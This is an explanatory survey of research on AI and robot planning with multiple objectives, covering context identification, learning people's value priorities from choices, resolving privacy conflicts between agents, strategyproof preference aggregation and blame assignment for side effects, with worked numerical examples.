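*Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents a method for teams of robots that don't know at the start which of several contexts they are in. The robots gather evidence about the context before they begin the task. For example, a group of underwater robots may be in a strong current, near sensitive coral, or in ordinary water, and each context has its own order of objectives.

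Observing certain landmarks can reveal which context applies, but often only if several robots observe them together. For example, a single robot can measure the water moving past it, but a ring of robots around a crevice can measure how the water circulates. The method first sends robots to the landmarks expected to rule out the most contexts. Once only one context remains, the robots plan their separate routes using that context's strict order of priorities, then change any routes that would cause collisions.

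In simulations of the underwater and warehouse domains, teams of five using the new method identified the context within 20 steps, while two earlier methods took 60 to 80. In a test with five physical robots, the new method finished all its planning in under six seconds, while the other combinations of methods took 40 to 120 seconds.

These results measure how fast the robots find the context, but not how often they get it wrong. Mistakes are impossible in the model because observations at a landmark never rule out the true context and observations elsewhere carry no information. Real sensors are noisier, and the researchers plan to allow for this in later work. The model also assumes that one context applies to the whole environment throughout the task, so it does not yet help a taxi that crosses the boundary between P and Q. Rustagi (2025), in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with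 Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, lists contexts that change over time among the problems still to solve.

Robots have a short list of possible contexts, but nobody has a complete list for general-purpose AI systems. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that these systems often fail because they pursue the wrong objective for the situation.

### Who ranks the contexts

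Contextual planning lets the order of objectives vary, but it still relies on a ranking of contexts that is the same everywhere, and someone has to choose that ranking before the robot starts. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that such priorities often rest on the subjective judgement of domain experts and have serious ethical implications.

The paper's examples show how much can depend on these choices. In a construction zone, a car gives avoiding uneven surfaces priority over pedestrian safety, an order few pedestrians would accept. In the warehouse, a narrow corridor that is both slippery and full of workers counts as a slippery area, where avoiding workers comes last. Normal operation also ranks above the worker zone, so when the plans for the two form a loop, the algorithm first revises the worker-zone plan, which is designed to keep robots out of people's way. Workers in the corridor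 might reverse that ranking even if a warehouse manager accepted it.

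## Learning value priorities from choices

A planner needs to know people's priorities, but few people could say what numerical weight they give to comfort, so researchers try to infer weights from choices. In their 2026 journal article on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call this value system learning and divide it into two tasks, learning the grounding (how well each option serves each value) and learning how much weight an agent gives each value.

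Software has to separate a person's weights, which are how much she cares about each value, from the grounding, which is how the options compare on each value, because her choice depends on both. A driver who takes the highway may care a great deal about saving fuel, or she may care only a little but know that the city route uses far more of it. If the software already has data on how the routes compare on fuel, it can use her choice to estimate her weights. The grounding and the weights can also come from different evidence, such as a questionnaire for the grounding and travel records for the weights.

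### Learning what a value means

To learn a grounding, the researchers rely on experts to compare two options on one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more sustainable. Observing behaviour would be less informative. If someone who cares only about sustainability always chooses route A over B and C, we learn that A is the most sustainable but not how B compares with C. That comparison matters later because a person who balances several values often takes a route that isn't the best on any one of them.

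The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts two options' scores into a number between 0 and 1:

*P*(*e* over *e*′) = exp *A*(*e*) / (exp *A*(*e*) + exp *A*(*e*′))

*A*(*e*) is option *e*'s score on the value, and exp is the exponential function. In the earlier route example, the city route scored −1.8 for efficiency and the highway −2.1. Since exp(−1.8) is about 0.165 and exp(−2.1) about 0.122, the formula gives 0.165 / (0.165 + 0.122), or 0.57. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a larger gap would give a number closer to 0 or 1.

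Researchers usually read such a number as a probability, here a 57% chance that someone judges the city route more efficient. The journal article instead treats it as the strength of the preference, and assumes that experts can supply it. A neural network starts with arbitrary scores, and training adjusts them until they imply the strengths the experts gave.

Simply asking which option is better can leave the grounding too vague. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* gives an example with three options, which we can think of as routes:

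| Route | Efficiency | Ecology, first grounding | Ecology, second grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both groundings rank the routes in the same order on each value, so both agree with every answer an expert could give about which route is better on that value. Suppose a traveller prefers X to Y and Y to Z. With the first grounding, weights of 0.6 for efficiency and 0.4 for ecology reproduce her preferences. No weights reproduce them with the second, because her preference for X over Y requires an efficiency weight above one-half and her preference for Y over Z requires one below it. Software using the second grounding would wrongly report that her choices don't follow any fixed weights, when the error is in its scores for route Z.

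Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that exact strengths prevent this. If a chain of comparisons links all the trips, the learned scores can differ from the true ones only by a constant added to every trip's score, which doesn't affect any choice. They also prove that when a score is a weighted sum of a trip's measured features, comparisons among well-chosen trips are enough if there is one more trip than there are features. With only fuel and time, that means three trips. They expect real datasets to need many more, because nobody knows in advance which trips to choose or whether the weighted sum is right.

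When experts can't give exact strengths, the researchers suggest asking them to rate each trip and putting the ratings into the same formula. The result then depends on the rating scale. Ratings of 4 and 3 on a five-point scale give a strength of 0.73, but doubling both to fit a ten-point scale raises the strength to 0.88.

### Learning one agent's weights

For the second task, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. For a driver, the procedure is as follows:

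1. Count how often she uses each road segment in her recorded trips.
2. Guess her weights and combine the value scores into a single reward for each segment.
3. Calculate a policy for that reward, in which better routes have a higher probability.
4. Predict how often someone following this policy would use each segment.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the record, and repeat from step 2.

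If she uses fuel-saving roads more often than the policy predicts, step 5 raises her weight for sustainability.

The method assumes that people choose according to their values and that anything else matters only to break ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people may not deliberate like this, and cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick intuitions drive most moral judgements. They hypothesize that a weighted sum can still reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation closely enough to be useful, but leave testing this on real decisions to future work.

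The article's two test cases are simulations with known scores and weights. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). Evacuating people from a fierce fire serves proximity well but may be unprofessional if the firefighter knows little about the building. The main difficulty is learning the grounding, because the same action can serve a value well or badly depending on the fire, the equipment and the firefighter's knowledge.

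The second case uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, measured by fuel use; comfort, measured by a discomfort score that rises with speed; and efficiency, measured by travel time. The weights are harder to learn here because the values are correlated. A short route often saves both time and fuel, so drivers with very different weights may all take it. The software can learn about their weights only from choices in which the values conflict.

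### One grounding, several value systems

Learning separate weights for each person requires a lot of data from everyone, while learning a single set for a whole society ignores differences between people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore describe a society by one shared grounding and several clusters of agents, each with its own value system. Each agent belongs to one cluster.

They evaluate such a description with three measures, all based on discordance, the share of pairs of options that two rankings put in a different order:

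- **Coherence** measures how well the shared grounding matches agents' own judgements about each value. It is 1 minus the average discordance between the two.
- **Representativeness** measures how well each cluster's value system matches its members' overall preferences. It is 1 minus the average discordance between an agent's preferences and those of her cluster.
- **Conciseness** measures how different the clusters are. It is the discordance between the two most similar value systems.

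Suppose a society has one cluster with two members, and the cluster's value system agrees with one member on nine of ten pairs and with the other on seven. Representativeness is then 0.8. Giving each member a separate cluster would raise it, but conciseness would fall to zero if the two clusters' value systems ranked every pair in the same order.

In their 2026 conference paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), where lower is better. This formula gives conciseness little influence. Raising conciseness from 0 to 0.1 lowers the score by about 9%, the same as raising representativeness from 0.900 to 0.909. Minimising the score therefore does little to keep the number of clusters small.

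### Three groups of rail travellers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* applied this approach to the Swiss rail choices described earlier. The data recorded which routes travellers chose, but not which they judged more comfortable. The researchers generated these judgements themselves, counting a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of these, they left the comparison to the model.

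Coherence was a perfect 1 in all ten runs. This shows that the model could reproduce the researchers' definitions, but not that the travellers shared them.

With only one cluster, the learned weights were 0.99 for comfort and almost nothing for time or cost, which would mean that Swiss rail passengers don't care how long a journey takes or what it costs. The paper suggests that the model exploited the 28% of cases in which any answer about comfort was allowed. Since the model's inputs included travel time and price, it could use "comfort" to represent whatever predicted people's choices. Coherence can't detect this, because those cases have no judgements to compare with the model's output.

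A comparison in the paper suggests the same thing. When the researchers learned the grounding first and then fitted weights to it, a single set of weights matched 75.0% of choices on average, compared with 80.7% when they learned both together. They regard this as an advantage of joint learning, but some of the improvement may come from changing what comfort means.

The three sets of weights mentioned earlier, with their average match of 84.5%, belonged to these clusters:

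| Travellers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Average match with members' choices |
|---|---|---|
| about 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| about 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| about 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

The clusters are very different. Even the two most similar value systems disagreed on about 43% of pairs, while two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half.

The algorithm always used as many clusters as the researchers allowed, from two to twelve, so the researchers had to choose the number themselves. They chose three because two clusters, despite having the best combined score, matched only 81.5% of choices. The smaller clusters, which emphasise time and cost, are easier to interpret than the large one because time and cost were clearly defined and comfort was not.

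### Asking new questions while learning

The conference paper extends the method to sequences of decisions. This creates a new problem, because a grounding can fit all the comparisons in a dataset and still be badly wrong about behaviour that nobody compared. A policy that maximises the learned scores may then lead to exactly that behaviour. The algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore collects new comparisons as it learns:

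1. **Make a first estimate.** The algorithm estimates the grounding, clusters and weights from existing comparisons. It keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes changes one at random, for example by adding or removing a cluster. It continues until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85.
2. **Act.** At each time step, it chooses one cluster's weights at random and takes an action in the simulation, usually the best one for those weights according to its current policy.
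3. **Ask.** At regular intervals, it shows pairs of recorded trajectories to a random group of agents. Each agent says which trajectory better serves each value and which she prefers overall.
4. **Regroup.** It moves each agent to the cluster whose value system best matches her overall preferences. It merges two clusters if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
5. **Refit.** It adjusts the grounding and each cluster's weights to match the answers. If coherence on a value falls below its best level so far, errors about that value can receive a larger penalty, so that the grounding takes priority over the weights.
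6. **Improve the policy.** It trains a single policy that takes weights as an input and can therefore act for any cluster.

The process lasts 200,000 time steps. In the firefighting task, the algorithm asks 11 of the 15 agents to judge 300 pairs each every 500 steps. These settings imply about 1.3 million answers on overall preference, an average of 88,000 per agent, plus as many again for each value. That is feasible with simulated agents but not with people, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer questions.

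### Results in two simulated societies

The firefighting society had five true value systems, with three agents each. The driving society had fourteen value systems, with two agents each. Its values were achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. All agents in a society shared one grounding. About 80% of each society's recorded trajectories came from a policy that was nearly optimal for the agent's own weights, and the other 20% came from random actions. The researchers kept half of each agent's comparisons for testing and ran every method ten times.

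They compared the new algorithm with the 2025 method, which does not involve asking new questions, and with PbMORL, a 2024 algorithm that learns from preferences but does not form clusters. To include PbMORL in the comparison, they gave it evenly spaced sets of weights, assigned each agent to the set that matched it best, and discarded the unused sets.

In the table, "lowest coherence" is the coherence of the value that each method learned worst. "Largest loss" is the biggest shortfall, across all possible weights, from using the clusters' policies instead of the best known ones. Losses in the two tasks are on different scales.

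| Task and method | Clusters found | Representativeness | Lowest coherence | Conciseness | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, 2025 method | 2 | 0.915 | 0.858 | 0.163 | 46.65 |
| Firefighting, PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.863 | 0.067 | 1.24 |
| Firefighting, new algorithm | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.17 |
| Driving, 2025 method | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.051 | 18.56 |
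| Driving, PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.649 | 0.031 | 1.78 |
| Driving, new algorithm | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.748 | 0.044 | 1.52 |

The new algorithm clearly did best in the firefighting task. In the driving task, it led PbMORL in representativeness by only 1.8 percentage points, and each method's results had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across runs. Its lead in coherence was larger. PbMORL used more clusters but matched agents' preferences less well, so more clusters don't guarantee a better match.

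In the firefighting task, the 2025 method matched 91.5% of agents' test comparisons, almost as many as PbMORL, but none of the policies based on its grounding scored above zero on both values. A user who checked only the method's predictions would have had little reason to expect such low policy scores.

The new algorithm's weakest result is a coherence of 0.748 for comfort in the driving task. Since the simulated agents all agreed on what comfort meant, a perfect learner would have scored 1. The learned grounding got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, so a cluster's weight for comfort partly measures the importance of something other than comfort.

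High coherence doesn't guarantee a sensible grounding either. In the firefighting simulation, evacuating people scores slightly lower on professionalism when the firefighter knows the building well. The journal article describes the opposite, that evacuating people without this knowledge is unprofessional. An algorithm that learned the simulation's rule exactly would still get a perfect coherence score, because coherence measures only agreement with the agents.

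### Fourteen value systems in about five clusters

In the driving task, the algorithm could use up to fifteen clusters but ended with about five. Merging clusters with nearly equal weights can't fully explain this drop, since the algorithm merges clusters only when each weight differs by less than 0.05 between them.

A more likely explanation is that agents with different weights often prefer the same options. In the firefighting simulation, for example, containing a fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity, while attacking it aggressively without prepared equipment scores 0.3 and 0.7. On these scores alone, anyone who gives professionalism a weight above 0.5 prefers to contain the fire, whether the weight is 0.6 or 0.9. The algorithm learns from preferences, so its data provide no basis for separating two agents who answer every question the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and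 colleagues suspect that this is also why the number of clusters varies between runs.

Merging therefore loses little on most comparisons, and five value systems still matched about 91% of agents' preferences. But the researchers had chosen the fourteen value systems because each led to a different best policy. Five policies for the whole society leave out at least nine of those, so some drivers get a car that follows someone else's preferences instead of their own.

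The average also doesn't show how the mismatches are distributed across agents. All 28 agents might have a match of about 91%, or twenty might have 95% and the other eight 80%. Someone deciding whether to deploy such a system would also want to know the match for the worst-represented agent.

The number of clusters, five, depends on the questions asked, the scoring formula and the starting point of each run, so it does not show that this society has five kinds of people. In some runs, two clusters had different preferences but the same policy, so the software behaved the same way for both.

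### Learning weights for each context

The methods above give each agent one set of weights for all situations. In their 2025 work on contextual value systems, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proposed learning the weights as a function of context. Each recorded choice would include the two options, the agent's preference and features of the context, such as whether the trip was for business. A second dataset would contain experts' comparisons of options on each value.

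They describe the learning task as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation has to respect the solution of another:

- Lower level: find the grounding *G*\* that best fits the experts' comparisons.
- Upper level: given *G*\*, find the function *W*ⱼ(*c*) for each agent *j* that best fits her choices across contexts *c*.

In practice, they suggest multiplying the grounding error by a factor λ and adding it to the other error. A large λ heavily penalizes changing what a value means to explain someone's choices. In the Swiss study, this protection worked only where the researchers had defined comfort, so a contextual model would also need expert comparisons that cover the difficult cases.

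The proposal was an extended abstract without experiments, and the group's 2026 conference paper still lists context-dependent value systems as future work. One obstacle is the amount of data required. Three values require two estimated weights per agent, because the third follows from the other two, so four contexts require eight. The Swiss travellers made nine choices each, which would leave about two per context. A practical system would probably have to assume that similar people change their weights in similar ways, or that many contexts share the same weights.

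### Why a choice changed

More data won't solve every problem, because the same change in behaviour can have several causes. Suppose a driver who has always taken the city route switches to the highway. She may have started to care more about fuel, or roadworks may have made the city route worse. She may now be taking her daughter to school, which isn't in the software's data. Or she may have missed her usual turn.

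A change in weights is hard to distinguish from a change in consequences because the formula multiplies the two. Suppose her weights are 0.8 for efficiency and 0.2 for sustainability. With the original scores, the city route is ahead by 0.08. If congestion doubled its disadvantage on sustainability from 0.8 to 1.6, the highway would be ahead by 0.08. She would also switch if the scores stayed the same and her weights changed to 0.7 and 0.3. To tell which happened, the software needs separate measurements of fuel use and travel time before and after the switch. It also needs to know what she believed about the roads, because people act on what they believe even when it is wrong.

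A person's choices can look inconsistent when their context isn't recorded. In the earlier example, Ana always takes route A on business trips and route B on leisure trips. If half her trips are for business and the software doesn't record their purpose, its records show only that she takes each route half the time. The efficiency weight that best explains this is about 0.55, at which she would be indifferent between the routes. The software would then treat her choices as random, although the purpose of each trip determines her route.

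Real inconsistency also makes weights hard to estimate. Suppose the driver faces the original two routes on a hundred identical days and takes the highway on sixty of them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting efficiency weight is about 0.36. But this estimate depends on an assumption about how reliably people choose the better option. Multiplying all the scores by four represents a driver who is more sensitive to differences between the routes, and the best-fitting weight then becomes about 0.64. The same choices therefore fit both a driver who puts sustainability first and one who puts efficiency first. Distinguishing between them would require choices between routes with different trade-offs, not more choices between these two.

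Different data would help to test each explanation:

| Possible cause | Data that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| New consequences | Measurements of what each option leads to, and the person's beliefs about it, before and after the change |
| Unobserved context | Records of purpose, passengers and deadlines, and whether the old choice returns when the old situation does |
| Error | The same choice offered again under the same conditions |
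| New weights | Choices between options with the same consequences before and after the change, including several different trade-offs |

Choices made when an old situation returns are especially informative. If the driver goes back to the city route during the school holidays, her priorities probably depend on whether her daughter is in the car. If she stays on the highway, a lasting change in her weights is more likely. But this conclusion depends on ruling out the other causes, and an unrecorded one, such as a new job with different hours, could also explain her choice.

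The simulated societies don't test whether software can make these distinctions, because the agents' weights never change and the researchers control both the consequences and the errors. The Swiss data are better in one respect, since the survey stated each route's time and cost, but no two travellers judged the same pair of routes. A more informative survey would vary the purpose of each person's trips and repeat some questions a few weeks later to measure how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed.

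## Agents with different priorities in a shared environment

Software that has learned its user's priorities perfectly can still harm other people. For example, if a phone app publishes Frank's location because he enjoys the attention, it also reveals the location of the uncle he is visiting, who would rather keep it private. An action that suits one person's ranking of values may go against another's, and often neither person knows the other's ranking. Researchers have tried several ways of handling these conflicts, which differ mainly in how much each agent has to know about the others.

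### Combining the preferences of everyone present

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents agents that consider the values of everyone an action affects. In its example, Frank is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank's phone can share his location with everyone, with common friends, or only with his mother, Grace. Social norms, a group's shared standards of behaviour, also affect the choice. Frank has promised to keep Grace informed, and Harold has forbidden him to publish Harold's location.

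The agent scores each policy on pleasure, privacy, recognition and security, separately for each man. Norms and the penalties for breaking them affect these scores. Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 and the other values 1. Harold gives privacy 4 and the others 1. The agent then applies a rule adapted from VIKOR, a method for decisions with several criteria:

1. For each value, it finds the best and worst scores that any policy achieves. A policy's loss on that value is weight × (best score − policy's score) / (best score − worst score). If all the policies tie, the loss is zero.
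2. It adds up each policy's losses to get *S*, and takes the largest single loss as *R*.
3. It rescales *S* and *R* so that the best policy on each gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and combines them as *Q* = *k* × rescaled *S* + (1 − *k*) × rescaled *R*. The lowest *Q* is best.

The number *k* sets the balance between the total loss and the largest individual loss, and the example uses *k* = 0.5. Frank's and Harold's separate losses can be calculated from the published scores.

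| Share with | Frank's loss | Harold's loss | Total (*S*) | Largest single loss (*R*) | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total loss, but sharing only with Grace has the lowest *Q*, because it avoids Harold's large loss of privacy. The agent has to choose the policy with the lowest *Q* only if that policy beats the others by a set threshold or is also best on *S* and *R*. Otherwise the agent may choose any policy whose *Q* is within the threshold of the lowest. The threshold reflects the user's attitude to risk, so if Frank's were 0.4, his phone could still publish Harold's location.

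Ajmeri and colleagues include *R* to apply the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours whatever leaves the worst-off person best off. However, *R* measures the largest loss on any one value, not the largest total loss to any one person. If Frank shares only with Grace, he loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, a total of 5, which is more than Harold would lose under either of the other policies. On these numbers, a rule that protected whoever loses most would rule out sharing only with Grace, though that policy may still be right because Harold asked Frank not to publish his location.

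### A simulated society based on a survey

To test the rule, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, about their attitudes to privacy. The students also chose who to share their location with (everyone, friends, companions or nobody) in eight situations, such as attending a graduation, hiking at night and visiting a drug rehabilitation centre. They chose once without guidance and once after reading which values sharing would promote or demote.

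The researchers then simulated 580 agents, ten for each student, who moved between the eight places and met co-workers, friends, family and strangers. They compared *Elessar* with three simpler strategies. The table gives the average experience of everyone affected, the average of the worst individual experience in each interaction, and fairness, which is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst accumulated experiences over a period. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

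| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Elessar* | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow the phone's owner | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Follow the majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |
| Share as little as anyone present wants | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |

*Elessar* roughly halved the worst losses while slightly raising the average. It also had the best worst-case experience and fairness in societies made up mostly of cautious, careful or carefree people, although majority voting gave a slightly higher average in the mostly carefree society.

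Sharing as little as possible did worst, even though it sounds safe. One student, for example, wanted to share publicly for security when stuck in a hurricane with family. Always deferring to the most private person present would prevent such sharing.

The fairness result is not very surprising, because a rule that penalises large losses should improve the worst outcomes. The researchers also decided in advance how much an agent's experience would suffer when the policy differed from the student's choice, and no student experienced the consequences. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) later applied the maximin principle to simulated agents that learn norms while harvesting resources. Societies whose agents used the principle had higher welfare, fairness and robustness than those whose agents did not.

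### Giving reasons for breaking a norm

*Elessar* looks for an action acceptable to everyone. Alternatively, an agent can do what its own values recommend and explain itself to whoever objects. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) studies how much such an explanation should reveal. In the paper's example, Bella comes to the office without a mask. She has eczema, which masks make worse, and the risk of infection in the office is low. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella can justify herself by saying the office is safe, without mentioning her eczema.

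The agents learn if-then rules, such as not wearing a mask with a colleague when there is no risk. An agent explains an action by giving the rules behind it, but leaves out any private fact unrelated to its own values or the listener's. The listener adds the remaining facts to its beliefs, works out what it would do in the same position, and accepts the explanation if that matches what the other agent did.

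The framework lets each agent hold different weights in different contexts. To illustrate the notation, Tzeng and colleagues describe an agent that gives health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 in a pandemic and reverses these weights in normal times. Their simulation took place entirely in a pandemic, and half of the 200 agents cared only about freedom while the other half cared only about health, so it tested differences between agents but not changes of context.

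The researchers compared three societies: one in which agents shared everything they knew, one in which they shared their complete rules, and one in which they shared rules filtered by values. They ran each simulation ten times.

| Measure | Share everything | Share complete rules | Share filtered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
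| Private information withheld | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |
| Departure from the agent's own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The filter let agents keep a quarter of their private information without making their explanations less acceptable. Acceptance rose by two percentage points, which is statistically significant but small. Some of that rise may have come from greater conformity rather than better explanations. Agents in the filtered society at first met more disapproval than agents in the other societies, then learned to depart from their own goals, so they may have had less to explain.

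### What an explanation costs

The filter protects people least when their priorities differ. Two freedom-loving agents can leave out facts about health, but when a freedom-loving agent meets a health-conscious one, facts related to either value are relevant, so the filter removes neither kind. If half of the encounters are between similar agents, and the filter removes about half of the private facts there, agents would withhold 25% of private facts overall, the figure in the table. Agents with mixed weights, such as 0.6 and 0.4, would withhold even less, because almost every fact relates to something they care about. They would need a cut-off below which a value no longer counts.

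Agents in the simulation can also see each other's type, so they don't have to reveal their values for the filter to work. In real encounters, learning what a stranger cares about may invade their privacy. Tzeng and colleagues leave the harm from lost privacy to future work. They note that this harm differs between, for example, revealing sensitive information and telling a chatbot about one's interests.

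Explanations also create an opportunity to lie. If Bella says that the office is safe, Alice's agent adds this to its beliefs without checking. Alice could perhaps check later, because the office's safety is a fact about the world, but a lie about one's own priorities is much harder to detect.

*Elessar* shows how such a lie can work. Suppose Frank tells his phone that pleasure and recognition each deserve a weight of 5 instead of 2. Sharing only with Grace now has a total loss of 11 and a largest loss of 5, while sharing with everyone still has a total loss of 4.5 and a largest loss of 4. Sharing with everyone wins because it is best on both measures, so Frank gets his way.

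Requiring each person's weights to add up to a fixed total would not solve the problem. Frank's true weights add up to 6, and if he gives all 6 to pleasure, sharing with everyone wins again. Harold can exaggerate too, but then the outcome depends on who exaggerates more, and an honest third person would have little influence. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and suggest sanctions and simulated guilt as possible remedies.

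The usual technical remedy is a procedure in which lying doesn't help. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls a procedure strategyproof if no agent can get an outcome it truly prefers by misreporting its preferences. A procedure could meet this standard by ignoring everyone, so the paper also requires unanimity, meaning that if everyone has the same preferences, the procedure must choose what they all consider best.

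Strategyproofness is hard to achieve in practice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) says the strict version is usually too restrictive and offers a method that only limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. One exception is the two-party model of *The Alignment Game* (2025), where honesty is at least as good as lying whatever the other party reports. However, parties in that model gain influence through how the process unfolds over time instead of through their reports.

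The same incentive affects people whose judgements train AI systems. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that they can gain by misreporting once they understand how the system combines their answers. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the alignment of people with conflicting preferences partly as a problem of designing rules that reward honesty. Inferring weights from past choices would give Frank less reason to lie, because he would have to act on his exaggerated preferences, but it would also require his phone to collect much more information about him.

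### Deciding without knowing the other's values

An agent can avoid these problems by not asking others about their values. In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (2016), Atkinson and Bench-Capon adapt value-based argumentation for an agent that knows its own values but makes no assumptions about anyone else's. They apply it to games from experimental economics, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (refuse to cooperate). If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives nothing.

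A player who cares only about her own money should defect, since that pays more whatever the other player does. Suppose instead that she values each unit of the other player's money half as much as her own. Atkinson and Bench-Capon measure gains and losses relative to the payoff of 1 that she can guarantee by defecting. In the table, *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates.

| Her action | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | Expected utility |
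|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 1 + 2*p* |
| Defect | 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 | 0 | 3.5*p* |

The two expected utilities are equal when *p* is about 0.67. Below that she should cooperate, and above it she should defect. The payoffs explain why she should cooperate with people she expects to defect. Cooperating with a defector lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 4, which she counts as 2. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers her payoff by 2 and raises his by 3, which she counts as 1.5.

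She may also dislike exploiting someone who trusted her. If her guilt at defecting against a cooperator is as bad for her as losing one unit of her own money, the value of that outcome falls from 3.5 to 2.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so she doesn't need to estimate *p*. Without guilt, she should still always cooperate if she values the other player's money at more than two-thirds of her own, and always defect if she values it at less than a quarter.

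An adviser can turn these calculations into arguments. He might tell the agent that, given her values, she should cooperate unless the other player is very likely to cooperate too. She might reply that he overestimates how much she cares about the other player's money, and he could then work out whether a lower weight would change his advice. When many other people are involved, the agent can treat them as one player, because her decision depends on the possible outcomes of her action and how probable each is. For example, someone deciding whether to avoid taxes needs to know whether enough people pay to keep public services running, but not which people pay.

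Atkinson and Bench-Capon also consider the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers to share a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A purely selfish player would offer as little as possible, but a review of 37 papers found an average offer of about 40%. In the model, different weights on a player's values can reproduce different customs. A player who cares only about her own money makes a low offer, while one who cares mostly about generosity, or about not angering the other player, offers half. Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose these weights knowing the experimental results, so the match shows that the model can describe the customs, but not that it can predict them.

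The method still requires some assumptions about other people. The player has to estimate what the other player will do, unless one action is always better. If she wants to benefit him, she also has to decide what counts as a benefit. The model assumes that he wants money, which is reasonable in an experiment but would not have helped Frank's phone recognize that Harold wanted privacy.

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) does not use probabilities. In its example, a cleaning robot has to water plants and empty bins while a customer may get in its way. The robot has no information about the customer's values and can't communicate with him. It considers everything he might do and chooses a plan that minimises its greatest possible regret. Regret is the gap between what the robot achieves and what it could have achieved given the customer's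 actions. The robot also rejects any plan if another is never worse and sometimes better. Parker and colleagues prove that the remaining plans are exactly those that minimise the robot's responsibility for failures, even after allowing for excuses. The robot has an excuse for a failure if preventing it required a plan that would have turned out worse had the customer behaved differently.

The model compares sets of achieved goals, but the same idea works with numbers. If a player values the other player's money half as much as her own, her regret could be as high as 0.5 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she should cooperate.

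### Harm that no agent causes alone

Sometimes each agent's plan is harmless alone and the combination is not. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor is a minor nuisance, but several at once block the way for workers. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide responsibility for such side effects among the robots:

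1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor works out the penalty for the side effects of all the plans together.
3. The monitor divides this penalty into a share of blame for each robot.
4. The robots plan again, with their tasks as the first priority and avoiding blame as the second.

Rustagi later described the last step as planning under an additional context, one in which side effects occur.

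To assign blame, the monitor calculates how low the penalty could have been if each robot, in turn, had changed only what it controls, such as the size of its shelf. Each robot's raw score is the average of the largest possible penalty and the reduction that robot could have achieved. The monitor then divides the actual penalty among the robots in proportion to these scores.

Suppose the penalty is 10, the largest possible. One robot could have reduced it to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, while another could not have reduced it at all. Their raw scores are 9 and 5, so their shares of the blame are about 6.4 and 3.6. Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend the formula to penalise robots less if they are already doing their best, and it does, but the second robot still gets over a third of the blame for something it couldn't prevent.

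In a test with two physical robots, the share of harmful states they encountered fell from 40.3% to 10.3%. The layout made some side effects unavoidable. Another method that also assigns blame, but without the same rescaling or generalisation to new situations, lowered the share only to 38.9%. In simulations with 25 robots, replanning for only the most blamed robots removed much of the penalty, which helps because replanning for every robot in a large system may be impractical.

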